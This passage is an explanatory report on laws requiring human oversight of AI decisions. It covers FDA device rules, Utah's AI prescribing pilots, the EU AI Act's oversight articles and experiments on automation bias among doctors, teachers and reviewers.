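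Once a device is on sale, FDA wants companies to watch for changes in its performance, including those caused by user behavior. But it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A reader study done before clearance may therefore remain the only evidence of how the human-AI team performs.

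### Software that doctors are supposed to check

Some clinical software avoids FDA review because a doctor is expected to check its advice. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support software isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one criterion excludes software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so AI for X-rays and mammograms remains a device. Another, usually called criterion 4, requires that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

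In its 2022 guidance on these criteria, FDA treated automation bias as a reason to regulate software, especially when doctors had to decide quickly. It revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

According to the legal commentary *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, published on JD Supra, FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from the criterion on supporting a professional's judgement, so doctors can use more software that doesn't count as a device. The National Law Review adds that FDA now considers the level of automation and time pressure under criterion 4. FDA therefore seems to have kept these concerns, but moved them to the question of whether a doctor can really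 review the basis for a recommendation.

People who can check a recommendation don't always do so, though, as Bansal and colleagues' experiment with explanations showed. The exemption depends on doctors catching the software's mistakes, yet a company that qualifies for it doesn't have to show FDA how often doctors catch them.

In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) also asks for views on how to assess the risk of devices built on generative AI, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. FDA proposes rating a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The seriousness of a wrong output depends partly on the catch rate, since an error that doctors nearly always notice does less harm than one they usually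 miss.

### Utah withdraws the reviewer in stages

Utah has taken a different approach with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. The state's pilot with the company Nolla Health began in October 2026 and runs for a year. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

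| Stage | Who issues the prescription | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Physician, on the AI's recommendation | Approves each one before the patient gets it |
| Next stage, 500 patients | AI | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| Final stage | AI | Reviews a sample every week |

The AI uses photographs of the face and answers about the patient's health to choose from preapproved treatments. It can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, only to adults, and not for severe acne.

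Reader studies measure how well doctors perform with a device because doctors will keep using it. In Utah, the doctor's review serves to test the AI, and the state can end that review once the AI seems safe enough. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked it to suspend an earlier pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Officials refused because physicians were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). They said that staff analyse each disagreement between the AI and the physician and score its risk, and that the AI must prove consistently safe before the next stage.

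Testing the AI is the right aim if it will eventually work alone, because the accuracy of the team won't matter then. The weakness is in using a physician's agreement to measure the AI's accuracy. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *k* the share of right recommendations that clinicians accept and *r* the share of wrong ones that they reject, then

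**agreement = p·k + (1 − p)·(1 − r)**

Physicians will agree with 96% of the recommendations of an AI that is 97% accurate if they accept 98.5% of its right recommendations and reject 85% of its wrong ones. They will also agree with 96% of the recommendations of an AI that is only 90% accurate if they accept 99% of the right ones and reject 31% of the wrong ones. Careless reviewers therefore make an AI look better, and a state that relied on agreement alone might withdraw the reviewers sooner. Having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's recommendation would reduce this problem, and so would planting a few wrong recommendations to measure how often physicians reject them (*r*).

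The stages are also short. If physicians find no harmful errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), assuming they would catch every such error. If they would catch only half, it could be 6%. If they also find none in another 500 patients, these limits fall to 0.5% and 1%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but it would not be very reassuring for riskier drugs. The pilot also has no group of patients treated by physicians without the AI, so it can't show whether the AI prescribes better than physicians do.

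Utah's permission doesn't settle whether the AI also needs the FDA's permission. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) temporarily relaxes some state rules for Nolla, but it leaves federal law in force and makes clear that the state isn't endorsing the product. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the AI is a medical device that the FDA should have reviewed first.

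Utah has approved two further pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could end with AI providing care without human review.

The state is also drafting a permanent law, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes. The draft, from November 2026, sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", which the draft defines as a provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual"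 before it reaches the patient. Nolla's AI would be assistive only in its first stage.

This definition would rule out approving prescriptions in bulk, but it covers what the provider does, not how many errors she catches. A physician could examine every prescription individually and still miss most of the wrong ones, as the less experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did with mammograms.

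## European and other rules that require human oversight

Utah's draft law covers only clinical AI, whereas the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems in many fields, including hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

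### What the Act requires

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. Providers must also enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

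The strictest rule is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Suppose each would confirm 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9%, but if they fall for the same resemblances, both could confirm as many as 30%. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often both people confirm a false match.

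Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. This is the accuracy of the system alone, *p* in the formula for team accuracy. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer could combine those logs with final decisions and correct answers to calculate a catch rate, but Article 26 doesn't require this.

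Annex IV, which lists what the provider's technical file must contain, is the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring a measured result for the team. The file must assess the oversight measures that Article 14 calls for and give the metrics the provider used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with other requirements, including those in Article 14. A regulator could read this as requiring the provider to measure oversight in some way. But the provider chooses the metric, and it might choose the share of reviewers who completed their training.

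None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to measure a team's accuracy or catch rate. If "effectively" implies such a test, the provider would have to run it before selling the system, when it may not have access to the people who will review the system's output. The deployer employs those people, but its duty is only to monitor.

Providers can also exempt some systems in these fields if they judge that the systems pose no significant risk. One ground is that the system is used only after a person has assessed the case, and isn't meant to change that assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers judge this themselves and that the Act sets no standard for the human's role. Someone who has already decided may still switch to the AI's answer, as doctors did in the heart-sound trial.

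### The new timetable and the missing standard

These duties don't apply yet. For the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The duties for these fields now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI embedded in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

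The delay was partly meant to allow technical standards to be ready before the rules apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025. If the final version requires only training and a stop button, few companies will have a reason to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

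The amendments also loosened the rules on monitoring systems after sale. Providers still need a monitoring plan, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Commission no longer has to set a binding template for it. Instead, the Commission will issue guidance by 2 September 2027, which could recommend tracking catch rates but couldn't require it.

### What reviewers need

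The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper on these problems, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists 12 mistaken assumptions, which Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) summarises. One is that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, although most systems can't detect their own limits well enough to do so. Others are that automation doesn't influence human judgement and that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it.

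According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), reviewers need a clear interface, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, and the authority to override it without fear of repercussions for their oversight to be effective. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) adds that riskier uses need more formal and fail-safe oversight.

These conditions matter because a reviewer who could lose her job for overriding the AI is a poor safeguard. But an experiment with Greek schoolteachers shows that people can have the authority and information they need and still leave errors uncorrected.

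### Teachers who left wrong marks in place

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers to check the suggested mark for a student's exercise. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. About half of them saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved 8 out of 10, and the others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved 2. The suggested mark was always 5, so it was too harsh in the first case and too lenient in the second. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

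The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would be three points away. The average was 1.39 points when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as an AI's. The researchers report that the AI label increased the gap by 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

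Even on the larger estimate, the AI label accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. Most of the gap also appeared when teachers thought they were checking a colleague, perhaps because people stay close to any mark they are given, or because some teachers thought a wrong answer deserved a larger deduction. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's complaint that automation bias is the only bias the Act mentions.

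It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of its effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. But on average, teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it more capable. The researchers also didn't assign these views at random, so the views may not have caused the marks.

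Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to the AI most, and these are the people a school might ask to supervise an AI grader. Each teacher marked only one invented case, for a 50-cent donation to charity, and might take more care with real students.

### Whether anyone could enforce the duty on automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They don't think a warning in the manual is enough to make reviewers aware of the bias. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they think the provider should have to check that its measures work.

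The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control than the deployer over the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles, what training she gets and whether she has to answer for her decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because Article 26 requires competent and trained reviewers. Their reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

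Proving a breach would be difficult. In the Nottingham study of mammograms, nearly half of the misses that radiologists made with the AI would probably have happened without it, so a court couldn't tell from one missed cancer whether the AI had caused it. Re-creating a workplace as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert psychologists, who could examine the working conditions and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

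It is even harder to prove that a reviewer deferred to the AI when people disagree about the right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, the provider of a hiring system promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal, and a reviewer might reasonably consider the list fair. EU discrimination law also depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. A reviewer who approves the list may be deferring to the AI or using her own judgement.

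Measures against automation bias could also make reviewers reject too many correct outputs. When the AI is very accurate, overturning even a few more correct outputs can cancel out a large increase in the share of errors they catch. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted some extra human error to keep humans making the decisions. The people affected by those errors might disagree with that choice.

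Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that even when a lender formally makes the decision, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's choice depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. But the court's test concerns how much the AI influences a decision, and a reviewer who accepts almost everything from a very accurate AI may still be making the best decisions available to her.

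### Checklists and forced errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers would oversee the system for a set time while researchers recorded which bad outputs the reviewers noticed and whether they corrected them properly.

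A checklist is cheap, but an organisation could pass it even if its reviewers caught no errors. A test needs specialists, and the organisation might have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff changed. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only in those cases would still miss an organisation that clearly passed the checklist but had inattentive reviewers.

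In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) proposes a simpler test. Providers would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and deployers would use it before launch and in training to see whether reviewers notice. In one example, the system recommends an insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the right one.

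This divides the work sensibly, since the provider builds the tool once and each deployer tests its own staff. But the guide sets no passing score, and AESIA allows the mode only in test environments because it could cause real errors in live use. Reviewers who know they are being tested may look harder for mistakes. The deployer would also need to record how reviewers treat correct outputs, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get the best score.

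### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these rules can do harm. He reviewed more than 40 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Agencies can nevertheless defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person may get the blame instead of the officials who chose the system.

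Later experiments support his point about legitimacy. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a person's. The difference disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal, though among Black liberal participants it only shrank. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. Their experiments show how the public reacts, but not whether agencies adopt worse systems as a result.

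Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuously assessing whether human control is effective.

Green's rule would need an exception for field trials. The best evidence on the Dane County bail score came from a field trial in a court that was already using it, which a strict ban on adoption without evidence would have prevented. Agencies and the public would also have to agree on what counts as effective oversight. In Dane County, for example, the score changed the judge's decisions without making them significantly more or less accurate.

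### Deciding what the reviewer is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers should first specify the person's role. They write that lawmakers too often try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, as if the result would combine the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". People and machines working together also create new problems, which need their own rules.

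They describe nine kinds of role. The table shows five of them, and its last column adds possible ways to test each one.

| Role | What the person is for | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors, bias and unsuitable outputs | Catch rate and right outputs overturned |
| Resilience | Taking over when the system fails | Performance in a simulated failure |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | Whether the reasons match how it was made |
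| Dignitary | Treating the people affected with respect | How those people describe the process |
| Accountability | Taking responsibility | Whether she could have changed the outcome |

Article 14 combines several of these roles. Overriding bad outputs is a corrective role, and pressing the stop button is a resilience role. A reviewer might miss most individual errors and still be good at shutting down a system that has clearly failed, so one score couldn't show whether she can do everything the article requires. Crootof and colleagues used the Act's 2021 draft as an example of what to avoid. They consider the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices more successful.

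### The case for a duty without a performance test

A legislator might still have good reasons to require oversight without requiring anyone to measure it. Small deployers see too few errors to measure it quickly. If a town council uses an AI on 300 benefit claims a year and it is wrong about 5% of them, the council would take more than six years to collect the 96 errors needed for a ten-point margin of error. Planting errors would be faster, but the council would need staff who know how to run such a study.

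A test also requires right answers, which many hiring and legal decisions don't have. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the only way to check a court's ruling is through another legal procedure. If the law required a score, organisations might concentrate on the errors that are easiest to count and focus less on people's rights.

Some parts of the oversight duty are useful even if no one measures how well the human and AI perform together. An inspector can quickly check whether reviewers have the authority and training to override the AI. A person who can explain a decision or hear an appeal may also be worth having, even if she doesn't make the decisions more accurate.

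These arguments are strong against requiring every deployer to run a study, but much weaker against requiring one from a provider that sells one system to hundreds of deployers for a narrow task with checkable answers. The provider could test a sample of typical reviewers and spread the cost over all its customers, as makers of image-reading software do when they run reader studies for the FDA. Because Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", a standard could require such a test from large providers and accept a checklist from small deployers.

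### How a fair algorithm can lead to unfair decisions

Testing only the system can also hide discrimination. In ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis describes a formal result from her work with Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin. If the person making the decision is biased, removing information such as race or sex from an algorithm can fail to reduce disparities in final decisions, or even increase them.

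Suppose people in groups A and B with the same finances are equally likely to repay a loan, but a loan officer wrongly believes that belonging to group B halves the odds. She approves anyone she thinks has at least a 75% chance of repaying. An algorithm that doesn't know applicants' groups gives two people with the same finances, one from each group, an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1. The officer approves the applicant from group A. For the applicant from group B, she halves the odds to 2 to 1, a 67% chance, and refuses the loan.

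Now suppose the algorithm does use the group, and the officer knows this. The group makes no difference to its prediction, so both applicants again get 80%. She has no reason to adjust a score that already takes the group into account, so she approves both. Both algorithms produce the same scores, but the one that ignores the group leads to the unfair decision.

The example depends on the officer trusting that the score accounts for the group. If she dislikes people in group B, neither algorithm will help. In some settings, the law may also forbid using group membership. Under Annex IV, the provider has to report the system's accuracy for particular groups, but those figures would not show the problem here. To find it, an evaluator would have to compare the officer's final decisions for the two groups.

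Gillis found the same gap in rules outside Europe. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to have the final say in federal agencies' high-impact decisions, but the bias tests it requires examine only the automated system. Washington State's facial recognition law has detailed rules on the software's error rates and requires "meaningful human review" of decisions. As Gillis describes it, the reviewer essentially needs only "the authority to alter the decision". A reviewer could therefore approve every match the software suggests and still meet that definition. The European court in the SCHUFA case, by contrast, looked at how far the score determined the outcome.
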